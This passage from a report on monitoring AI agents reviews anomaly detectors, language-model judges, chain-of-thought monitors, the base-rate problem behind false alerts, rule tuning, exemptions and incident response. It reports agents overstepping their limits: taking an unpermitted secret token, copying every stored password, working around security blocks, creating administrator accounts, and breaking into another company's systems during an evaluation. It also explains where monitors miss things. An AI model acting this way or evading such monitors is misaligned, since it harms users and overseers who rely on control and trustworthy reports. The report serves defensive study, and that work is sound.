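| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 5% | 0.92 | 32 ms |
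| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 98% | 6% | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 97% | 10% | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 94% | 23% | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 82% | 17% | 0.81 | 892 ms |

The best judge caught more abnormal runs than Trajectory Guard but took almost 19 times as long. A half-second delay matters if the check has to finish before each action, but hardly matters if the check runs after the session ends. Trajectory Guard's time was measured on a graphics processor, and on an ordinary processor it took 161 milliseconds. The judges were older or inexpensive models, so current ones may well be more accurate.

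Checking that a run matched its task and checking the run's form both improved detection. Training with both the matching error and the rebuilding error, which measure these two things respectively, gave an F1 of 0.92 on the tuning data, compared with 0.82 for the matching error alone and 0.75 for the rebuilding error alone. Long runs were harder to judge because the 128 numbers used to represent a run cannot hold every detail. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

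Advani also tested the model on abnormal runs from other sources. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security test set, and 92% of 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set included normal runs, so these tests give no false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard gives one verdict for the whole run, so an analyst would still have to find the faulty step.

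How well sequence models detect attacks depends heavily on what the logs contain. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained a network on RAS-Eval with two sorts of record and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attacked run above a random normal one (guessing gives 0.5). The network reached 0.64 with tool names, response lengths and similar details, and 0.92 with the text of the calls and responses. Even with the text, in one test it caught 37% of attacks that altered only a tool's inputs, compared with 87% of those that altered both inputs and outputs. A lookup of the wrong customer differs from a legitimate one only in its input and the record returned, so logs without the text of calls and responses would probably be useless for detecting it.

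New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from a trained sequence model, which is roughly what happens when every tool is new, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. Without that precaution, the shop might get many false alerts after replacing the support agent's tools.

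### TrajAD and the faulty step

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to read an agent's reasoning, actions and results, judge whether anything went wrong, and give the number of the first faulty step. Locating that step makes the task harder than the one TraceAegis, by a different team, set its detector.

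The researchers started with runs from AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical settings. Another model checked them for sound logic, and 34,436 passed. The team then made a faulty version of each run in three stages:

1. Software chose a step, usually from the middle of the run, and introduced a fault. It might put in a wrong argument, add a pointless detour, or signal that the task was finished while the agent carried on.
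2. A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the fault.
3. Software recorded the altered step as the right answer.

This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which the team paired with their originals. People checked 500 of the results and agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

The team tested the detector on a tenth of the data and compared it with models that had no training for the task. The detection scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs, so they are not directly comparable with Advani's. To locate a fault correctly, a model had to give the right step number and a description that resembled the actual fault. Without the description requirement, models could score about 71.5% by guessing the step number.

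| Model | Macro-F1 | Fault located |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 64% | 9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained | 31% | 3% |

Training therefore helped much more with locating faults than with detecting them. The same was true when the team left the simulated physical tasks out of the training data. Macro-F1 on those tasks was 83%, compared with 84% with full training, but the share of faults located fell from 53% to 38%.

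Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem, but the largest one they tried had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They give no figures for delay, although they intend TrajAD to check an agent at regular intervals and return it to the step before the fault. TrajAD fails to locate nearly half of the faults. A correct step number would save an analyst a lot of reading, but a wrong one could waste time or distract from the real fault.

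### Do altered runs resemble real trouble?

Altered runs give researchers exact labels and as many examples as they need, while real incidents offer neither. But the alterations can be unrealistic. In one of Advani's examples, the agent closes a music app and then continues to fetch music charts. A hijacked agent, by contrast, uses what it finds in its later steps. TrajAD's faulty runs are more coherent because the later steps follow from the fault, but they contain bungled or wasteful work instead of attacks. An agent can steal an address in a short, efficient run. An agent or an attacker may also try to make harmful activity look ordinary.

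Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity in using GPT-5 to produce the anomalies. Abbasi and colleagues show how serious this problem can be with five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of artificial runs. They tested the detectors on recordings of real models from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test Progent. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo.

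The detectors had partly learned to recognise traces of how the researchers made the data. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training runs but under 5% of attacked ones, because each type of run had its own template. In AgentDojo, 99.6% of the successfully attacked runs contained at least one of five fixed phrases, and none of the benign runs did. A detector can score almost perfectly on such data without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

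Abbasi and colleagues did not test Trajectory Guard or TrajAD, so those models may not share the fault. TrajAD's result on unfamiliar tasks is mildly encouraging, but the team had altered those runs in the same way. Anthropic's reviewing model missed 17% of real oversteps but only 5.7% of artificial thefts, which is consistent with the AgentDrift experiment. The gap may be partly because oversteps are harder to recognise than thefts. There were also only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for real oversteps could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

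### A language model as judge

In the fourth method, a language model receives the task and some or all of the trace, and judges whether the actions fit the task. It usually explains its verdict, so an analyst can check the reasoning. The method needs no baseline or examples of attacks, but every review requires another call to a model.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a judge released by Meta. It uses the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but not tool results, to decide whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On AgentDojo it reached an AUROC of 0.93 without training on that data, far above the detectors trained on AgentDrift. However, Meta may have refined the judge's instructions with AgentDojo in mind.

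AlignmentCheck's false alarm rate varied widely with the model and the data. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, it caught 90% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and flagged 17% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and flagged 4%, but on AgentDrift the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless runs. When attacks are rare, even a 4% false alarm rate can mean that most alerts are false.

A judge typically fails by misjudging what the user has allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

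Judges can still block far more dangerous commands than people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The judge missed 12% of a separate set of artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against taking that as the miss rate in real use.

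### Comparing with the task or with the past

The support agent's run on the opening-hours question is typical of its past behaviour, so a baseline gives no reason to flag it. But a judge that has read the ticket can see that answering the question didn't require anyone's address. Other runs are unusual but appropriate for their task.

| | Usual for this agent | Unusual for this agent |
|---|---|---|
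| **Fits the task** | One lookup for a question about a parcel | A bulk export that the finance department needs for its accounts |
| **Does not fit the task** | A lookup of customer 1182 for a question about opening hours | 4,000 lookups for a question about a parcel |

Comparing actions with a baseline flags those in the right-hand column, including the harmless export. Comparing them with the task flags those in the bottom row. Only the theft of 4,000 records would trigger both checks.

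Comparing an action with past behaviour works better when the task itself is the problem. If an employee asks the agent for a former partner's address, the lookup does exactly what she requested. A judge might flag the request, but it would find no mismatch between the request and the action. Her past requests could show that she had never before asked about a customer without an open ticket. Past records also help detect harm spread over many runs. One unnecessary lookup may seem excusable, but a count over three months could show that the agent has made ten a day since an update.

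The shop would also have to decide what counts as the task. Anthropic gives its judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out tool results because they may contain hidden instructions, and the agent's messages because they might persuade the judge to make a bad decision. This works for a coding agent whose user describes the job, but the shop's agent gets its job description from the ticket, which arrives as a tool result. Without the ticket, the judge would have only the standing instruction to answer customers, and almost any lookup fits that. But showing it the ticket would expose it to the same untrusted text the agent reads. As a compromise, a separate program could extract the customer's question and pass only a short summary to the judge, although that program could make mistakes too.

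### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that combines several of these methods. It reads the logs and traces that an agent produces in the OpenTelemetry format, including the text of prompts and responses. It analyses them separately from the running agent, so it does not slow the agent down. There are three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small trained models pick out unusual sessions.
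2. A slower analysis reasons about each of those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in ordinary language.
3. A closer examination covers individual tool calls, their details and their history within the conversation.

The service looks for unsafe use of tools, abuse of an identity's privileges, faults that spread or repeat in a loop, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. Its findings go to the same Google security console as those of the rule-based service.

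Layers save money because the expensive analysis covers only a few sessions, but they limit the detection rate. If the first layer flags 80% of harmful sessions and the second recognises 90% of those, the service catches 72% of harmful sessions. The opening-hours run might never reach the second layer, where a comparison with the ticket could reveal the problem. Google's overview gives no accuracy figures, so a customer would have to stage some misuse to measure the accuracy.

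The service is not yet widely available. Customers must request access, run their agents on Google's platform, build them with Google's Python toolkit and keep the logs in the United States. They must also turn on message text recording. Because the service analyses actions after they happen, it can shorten an incident but cannot prevent the first harmful step.

### OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning

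Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of intent that do not appear in the actions. For example, if an agent fails a difficult task, its tool calls may not show whether it made a mistake or failed on purpose, but its reasoning might.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only under certain conditions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names two, legibility and coverage. Legibility means that a person can follow the text, and coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The paper treats faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, as a separate matter.

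OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that covers all use of the model Astra with tools, by the company and its customers. The monitor reads the model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wants and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Low ratings are often for exaggerated claims of success. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, switching off monitoring or uploading private data to an unapproved service. Level 4 means the behaviour appears to be part of a wider plan against the user's or company's interests. Only false positives and artificial tests have ever received a level 4 rating.

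In one level 3 example, a user asked an agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had not given it permission to take the token. A baseline might have missed this, because reading settings is normal for a coding agent.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). These flags are not confirmed misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning, so the monitor may have had less evidence to flag. A separate test in simulated workplaces provides better evidence of an improvement because it counted harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases.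 With the usual instructions about when to ask for confirmation, the rate of these outcomes fell from 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.0% for Astra.

Astra can also do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, which reduces monitoring coverage. OpenAI thinks monitors can detect many severe, destructive kinds of behaviour from actions alone, but not some subtler ones. If later models show similar declines, it expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

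OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic's judge is designed to ignore it. Reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind harmless-looking actions, but it can also contain a persuasive excuse. Anthropic regards the approaches as complementary. An organisation with access to the reasoning could run one judge with it and another without, and if the two disagreed, an analyst would have good reason to read the run.

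## Why most alerts are false alarms

All of these detectors flag some harmless runs, and harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones. A detector can therefore be right about 99% of harmless runs and still raise far more false alerts than true ones. The problem is worse for coding agents because much of their ordinary work resembles what intruders do.

### Precision and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for reasoning backwards from evidence to its cause, in this case from an alert to whether the session behind it was harmful. Let H mean that a session is harmful and A that the detector raises an alert. P(A | H), the probability of an alert given a harmful session, is the detection rate. P(A | not H) is the false positive rate, and P(H | A) is precision. According to Bayes' rule:

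P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / P(A)

An alert comes from either a harmful session or a harmless one, so P(A) is the sum of two terms:

P(A) = P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)

Precision is (detection rate × P(H)) / (detection rate × P(H) + false positive rate × (1 − P(H))), where P(H), the base rate, is the share of sessions that are harmful.

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, 10 of which are harmful, and its detector flags 95% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

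- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Precision: 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Analysts would find about one real case in every 1,050 alerts. Catching all 10 harmful sessions would barely change that, because it adds only half a real alert on average. Halving the false positive rate would almost double the share of alerts that are real. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 9.5 false ones, which requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

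Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of them, precision would still be 58%. But with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even perfect detection would give a precision of only about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

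The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson's example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Quoting a detector's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, encourages the same mistake. The company's detector classifies 99% of sessions correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of them correctly.

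The table shows the precision of a detector with a 95% detection rate at different base rates. The last column matches the company's rate of 10 harmful sessions in a million.

| False positive rate | 50% harmful | 2% harmful | 0.1% harmful | 0.001% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 28% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 49% |

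### Tests with too many attacks

Most published tests of agent detectors resemble the left side of that table. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. They then calculated how some detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacked. A simple detector with an AUROC of 0.88, which looks respectable, would have a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

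AlignmentCheck, the language model judge, had a precision of 32% on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 10% with Llama 3.3, assuming a 2% attack rate. The real attack rate is probably lower, since 2% means 20,000 attacked sessions in every million, and a lower rate would reduce precision further.

Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. The simple detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An organisation whose agents often do odd but legitimate things should therefore expect more false alarms than it would see in a test on routine tasks.

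*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for its detector of failed runs, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, and recommends that organisations set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can handle. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict harmful behaviour, reports precision at a stated base rate. If more papers did this, buyers could compare detectors under conditions closer to their own.

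### Coding agents and rules for intruders

A detector's false positive rate can rise when harmless activity changes, even if the detector stays the same. *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026), by the security company Sophos, describes this happening on computers that run coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It uses one week of June 2026 data from Sophos' detection software for Windows, whose rules either block an action or only record it. The table gives the categories that agents triggered on the most machines.

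| Rules that blocked an action | Share | Rules that only recorded it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Evasion | 38.5% |
| Execution | 28.8% | Command and control | 34.0% |
| Programs with a low reputation | 4.1% | Execution | 11.1% |

Credential access means reading stored passwords or keys. Execution means running code in ways attackers often do, evasion means avoiding detection, and command and control means contacting outside machines that could be sending instructions. Coding agents run scripts, start other programs and make network connections all day, so they easily match detection rules for these behaviours.

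The most common credential rule, which accounts for 42.6% of that category, detects programs that decrypt login data stored in a browser. One trigger was a popular add-on that lets coding agents operate a browser for their users. Sophos considers this use almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right. Another rule, more than five years old, detects an unusual way of formatting text that attackers used to disguise their scripts. Agents now write scripts with similar formatting, so Sophos has made the rule more specific.

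Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners distinguished false alarms, where no security event had occurred, from "benign triggers", where a rule had correctly matched something the organisation had a legitimate reason for. They attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. The browser add-on is a benign trigger because a program did decrypt login data. The formatting rule came closer to raising a false alarm because it flagged a style of writing as an attempt to hide. Rewording a rule can prevent a false alarm, but an analyst needs to know who ran the program and why before dismissing a benign trigger.

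Sophos also describes a case in which the agent Codex kept trying after its actions were blocked. Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official Python website with a tool built into Windows. Attackers often use the same tool to download malicious software, so a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations and, about ten minutes later, switched to a different built-in tool, which another rule blocked.

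Defenders used to treat switching tools after a block as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple malicious script repeats its fixed steps or stops, while a person looks for another way in. Coding agents now also switch tools whenever a command fails, for harmless reasons. Suppose 80% of intruders switch tools after a block, and one harmless session in 10,000 used to include such a switch. Seeing one would have multiplied the odds of an intrusion by 8,000. If coding agents raise the harmless figure to one session in 100, a switch multiplies the odds by only 80. Switches are still worth recording, but they are no longer enough to identify a human intruder.

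Sophos gives no totals for the machines or agent sessions it studied, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from its figures. It also did not confirm that every action was harmless. In one case, Cursor tried to add a script to run at startup, and Sophos could not establish what the script was for. Sophos calls the study a first pass and says the shift so far is not large.

### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

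A larger study gives an idea of how rarely such alerts are about an attack. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. They included alerts about coding agents, employees' use of AI services, and emails that mentioned AI companies. Intezer sorted them by the activity behind each alert:

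| Category | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that matched an older detection | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risky use | No compromise, but a real exposure | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | 15 |

None of the confirmed attacks was carried out by an organisation's own agent. The attacks Fishbein describes were mostly fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies to appear trustworthy. One fake invoice mentioned a contract with Anthropic. These emails are not evidence of how often agents misbehave, so the precision of the alerts about agents was below 0.02% if only attacks count as harmful.

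Precision was almost 6% if alerts about risky use also count as correct. In one case, an agent that needed a single token copied every password and key stored on a Mac into a temporary file. In another, an AI code editor opened a connection that made part of a developer's computer reachable from the internet. Most of the risk came from agents whose users had switched off requests for permission. No attacker was involved in these cases, but a security team would want to correct this sort of overstepping or careless setup.

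The boundary between the categories is not entirely clear. Fishbein's examples of real attacks include an AI code editor that copied part of a computer's memory in a way that can expose passwords, apparently while trying to fix a bug. This looks like risky use under the study's own definitions. The attack category contains only about 15 alerts, so classifying a few of them differently could change its share considerably.

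Intezer's software had also processed the same alerts automatically as they came in. It classified 79.8% as benign and closed 81.7% without showing them to anyone, so it closed at least 1.9% of all alerts, or about 1,400, that it had not classified as benign. It passed 5.4% to a human analyst and marked the rest for follow-up. Fishbein gives no error rate for these decisions.

Severity labels were a poor guide to real threats. More than half of the "critical" verdicts came from one detection at one customer, where a coding agent was setting up a developer's working environment. Anthropic's genuine installer for its Claude desktop app set off ransomware alerts at several companies. For the noisiest detections, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign. An exception, with only 37% benign, was a detection that often flagged agents running without permission requests.

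Fishbein's growth figures are less reliable. The post reports a rise of 685%, or 7.9-fold, from February to June 2026, but gives this figure both for the share of alerts related to AI and for their number. Both can be true only if the total number of alerts hardly changed. The post also reports an 18-fold rise in six months, without monthly counts or a starting date. Any six-month period must include time outside February to June, the only months for which Intezer considers its reporting stable. The post describes the volume as doubling and tripling from month to month, but four doublings alone would give a 16-fold rise, about twice the 7.9-fold figure. Intezer was also adding customers during the study. AI-related alerts probably did increase a good deal, but the post does not establish how fast.

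### What the alerts leave out

Sophos and Intezer both sell detection products. Intezer's service automatically investigates alerts, including minor alerts that people often ignore, so a finding that harmless alerts overwhelm analysts helps its sales. Sophos has an interest in presenting its rules as correct even when they block harmless work.

Independent research also found that few alerts come from successful attacks, although it studied older network alerts rather than AI agents. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one security operations centre received over four years. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while 27% concerned failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. That 0.01% came from 11 known attacks, or roughly a thousand alerts per attack, so the number of alerts is a poor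 estimate of the number of attacks.

Both studies start from alerts, so they provide no evidence about attacks that no rule caught. If someone tricked the shop's support agent into emailing one customer's address to a stranger, endpoint software, which watches individual computers, would probably record nothing unusual. *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026) quotes a security executive who says that conventional endpoint tools cannot see agents that operate inside other companies' platforms. SentinelOne sells products for monitoring agents, but the limitation is real because an endpoint tool has no access to another company's computers.

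Intezer found no attacks by customers' own agents among the 73,000 alerts, but the true rate may not be zero. Even if the alerts were a random sample and Intezer classified every one correctly, a rate as high as one attack in about 24,000 alerts would still be statistically plausible. A large company could receive that many alerts in a few weeks once agents become common.

### Retuning old rules

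Fishbein thinks the most valuable step for most security teams is tuning their noisiest old detections. Sophos' formatting rule is a good candidate because attackers and agents use that formatting for different purposes, so engineers can add conditions that distinguish the two. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) makes a related argument for better network rules. It cites research that found unspecific rules create a lot of unnecessary work, and contrasts fixing those rules with "end of pipe" software that sorts the alerts afterwards.

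In Intezer's figures, about 941 of every 1,000 AI-related alerts are noise, 58 are about risky use, and 0.2 are about attacks. If tuning could remove nine tenths of the noise without losing any other alerts, about 152 would remain. Of these, 38% would concern risky use, up from 5.8%, but still only 0.13% would concern attacks. Tuning is therefore a good way to find unsafe setups, but on its own it cannot produce a set of alerts that are mostly about attacks.

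Filtering out false alarms can also remove true alerts. Rules that protect passwords and keys often match harmless agent activity, but Sophos recommends keeping some of them because the activity is risky whoever starts it. Lowering the severity of such alerts is also unsafe if analysts then ignore them. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and nearly 2% of those on endpoints, began with alerts initially rated low or informational.

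### Exempting known agents

An exemption makes detection software ignore activity that matches a rule if a named program caused it. A company might exempt Claude Code from all its endpoint rules, which would quickly remove thousands of false alarms. But if an attacker takes over the agent through prompt injection, the harmful actions still come from the same program, with the same user account and the same valid signature from the software's maker. The exemption still applies, so the detection software raises no alert about the takeover.

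Past alerts can make this exemption look safer than it is, because they provide little evidence about what would happen if somebody took the agent over. Analysts may reasonably conclude that a rule is useless for an agent after 3,000 false alarms in six months, but all of those alarms occurred while nobody had taken the agent over.

Elastic, another security company, published an ambiguous case in August 2026. On a developer's Mac, a Claude Code session logged in to a web application, made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed components to keep that connection open after a restart. The records fit a developer using a private dashboard remotely, but they also fit something more serious. Elastic recommends against closing such alerts automatically just because a trusted agent started the activity. Vuksan (2026) draws a similar lesson from the breach of the phone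 software company 3CX in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, and wants AI systems to have stronger evidence before they close alerts.

Narrow exemptions are safer. The Hacker News (2026), summarising Sophos' advice, suggests limiting them by the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the website it downloads from. Downloading Python from the official site would then cause no alert, but downloading from an unknown address still would. Access to stored passwords should never be exempt. At the online shop, staff could exempt the finance department's end-of-quarter exports from the bulk-export alert, but keep the alert for other departments and for files sent outside the company. The exempted exports should still be logged, since an analyst may need the records later.

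Exemptions also require a list of the agents an organisation uses. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that one large American company had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 on its computers. The figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which presented it at the launch of a product for finding and protecting agents. If it is anywhere near typical, exempting only the approved agents would leave most of the false alarms, and exempting every program that looks like an agent would exempt thousands that nobody has checked.

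### Separate environments

Fishbein also suggests running agents in a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine. This limits what an agent can reach and makes its activity easier to distinguish from the user's. An attempt to decrypt browser passwords on the user's own system would again be a strong sign of trouble, because the coding agent would no longer be running there and causing false alarms. The sandbox need not contain any personal passwords.

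This is a better remedy than a broad exemption because it reduces both false alarms and the damage from a takeover. It works less well for an agent that needs the user's logged-in browser or private keys, since someone has to give it access to them again. It would do almost nothing for the support agent, because any damage it did would come through the lookup and reply tools.

### Combining weak signals

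A system can also require several signals before raising an alert. In Splunk's security software, each minor finding adds to a risk score, so five findings that are each too weak to justify an alert can together trigger one.

Bayes' rule explains why this can work so well. In the company's million sessions, suppose that it has three detectors like the first one, each with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If their results are independent, requiring agreement changes the numbers as follows:

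| Detectors that must agree | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Three | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |

The drawback is that the detection rate falls from 95% to 86%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a general model of surveillance. False positives fall very quickly as the required number of matching signals rises, but the loss of true matches eventually offsets some of the benefit.

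The assumption that detectors raise false alarms independently is weak, as it was for Salesforce's combined baselines. A coding agent that installs software may start a new program, contact an unfamiliar server and run an oddly formatted script within a few seconds, which sets off several rules at once. If half of the harmless sessions that trigger the first detector also trigger the second, requiring both to trigger leaves 5,000 false alerts, and precision is below 0.2%. Exabeam warns that indicators which trigger frequently can inflate a session's score, so it adjusts their contribution.

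The signals therefore need to measure different things. For the support agent, a customer writing from work about a present could trigger both a lookup of someone other than the sender and an email to an unfamiliar address. A judge's verdict that the lookup did not fit the ticket would add information that neither of those signals provides. Elastic similarly advises analysts to treat a surge in the programs an agent starts as background activity until it coincides with something more serious, such as access to passwords or a new external connection.

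*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem as Axelsson, that responding to every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. However, an agent can do a lot of harm while the shop waits for more evidence. At one lookup per second, the support agent could read another 600 customer records in ten minutes, so the shop should allow only a short wait when the first signal concerns customer data.

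## How flagged actions are reviewed and stopped

An agent can keep working while an alert about it waits, so an organisation has to decide in advance who reviews alerts, what they check and what they may stop. Much of this work is routine, and software can do part of it, but the hard part is deciding when to interrupt an agent that may be doing nothing wrong.

### One alert from flag to decision

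Suppose a rule fires after a support agent looks up three customers other than the person who wrote the ticket, then sends an email to an address not on file.

The analyst on duty starts with the context. The trace shows that the ticketing system started the run and no employee took part. The ticket comes from a man who says he manages an office and asks where his colleagues' parcels are. The agent's permissions cover everything it did. Its email lists three people's names, home addresses and delivery dates.

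On its own, this looks like an agent that tried too hard to help. The analyst then searches for other alerts with the same recipient, account or time, and finds two from the past hour. The tickets were worded differently, but the replies went to the same address. The three runs disclosed the details of 11 customers in total. If each alert had gone to a different analyst, all three analysts might well have closed theirs.

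Next the analyst sets the severity, which depends on how much harm the agent has done, whether anyone can undo it and whether it is continuing. Anthropic graded the severity of flagged sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because an agent can do something destructive on request. At the shop, nobody can unsend the emails and a fourth ticket could arrive at any minute, so she rates the group as high severity.

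The analyst can now close the alert, follow it up or pass it on. If a mother had asked about presents for three children at her own address, the analyst would close the alert with a note. If the man worked for a known business customer, she might phone the company first. With 11 customers affected, she passes the case to the manager who can suspend the agent and decide whom to warn.

An AI model can gather much of the information. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team uses a triage agent to help handle alerts about its coding agent, Codex. The triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals, and any allowed or blocked network connections. It passes its analysis to the team, who separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation. At the shop, a triage agent would have to read the tickets, which may contain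 hidden instructions, so it should not be able to close serious alerts alone.

### Questions for the reviewer

The reviewer's first question is whether a person or an agent acted, because the account name may not settle it. If the database logged a lookup under the agent's account but the agent's trace contains no such call, someone may have stolen the credential. Pausing the agent would then achieve nothing. The other questions are:

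- Who asked for the action: an employee, a customer, another agent or nobody?
- What did the task require, and did the agent go beyond it?
- Did anyone with the authority to approve this particular action do so?
- What did the agent read just before it acted?
- Which data or systems did the action affect, and can anyone undo it?
- Is the same thing happening in other runs?

Finding out who took an action does not show that the action was acceptable. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert about unusual network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. About two weeks later, agents in that evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems.

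### Responses in order of force

The shop can respond in several ways, from a note in the log to ending the run.

| Response | What the shop would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Mark the run so that later counts include it | The agent continues |
| Notify | Message the support manager | Harm continues until she reads it |
| Hold for approval | Keep replies to unfamiliar addresses until someone approves them | Honest customers wait |
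| Narrow permissions | Limit each run to the record of the customer who wrote | Legitimate questions about other people's orders fail |
| Revoke credentials | Make the database refuse the agent's account | Every agent that shares the account stops working |
| Pause | Suspend the run and keep its state for inspection | Tickets pile up |
| Terminate | End the run | Unfinished work and anything held only in memory are lost |

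The order is approximate. Revoking an account that forty agents share disrupts far more work than pausing one of them. Pausing can also cause damage if it interrupts an operation halfway, such as a transfer that has left one bank account but not yet reached the other.

Stronger measures don't replace weaker ones. Ending a run doesn't invalidate a credential that an attacker has copied, and an account the agent created remains after that credential is revoked. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders ended six sets of programs that its agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages.

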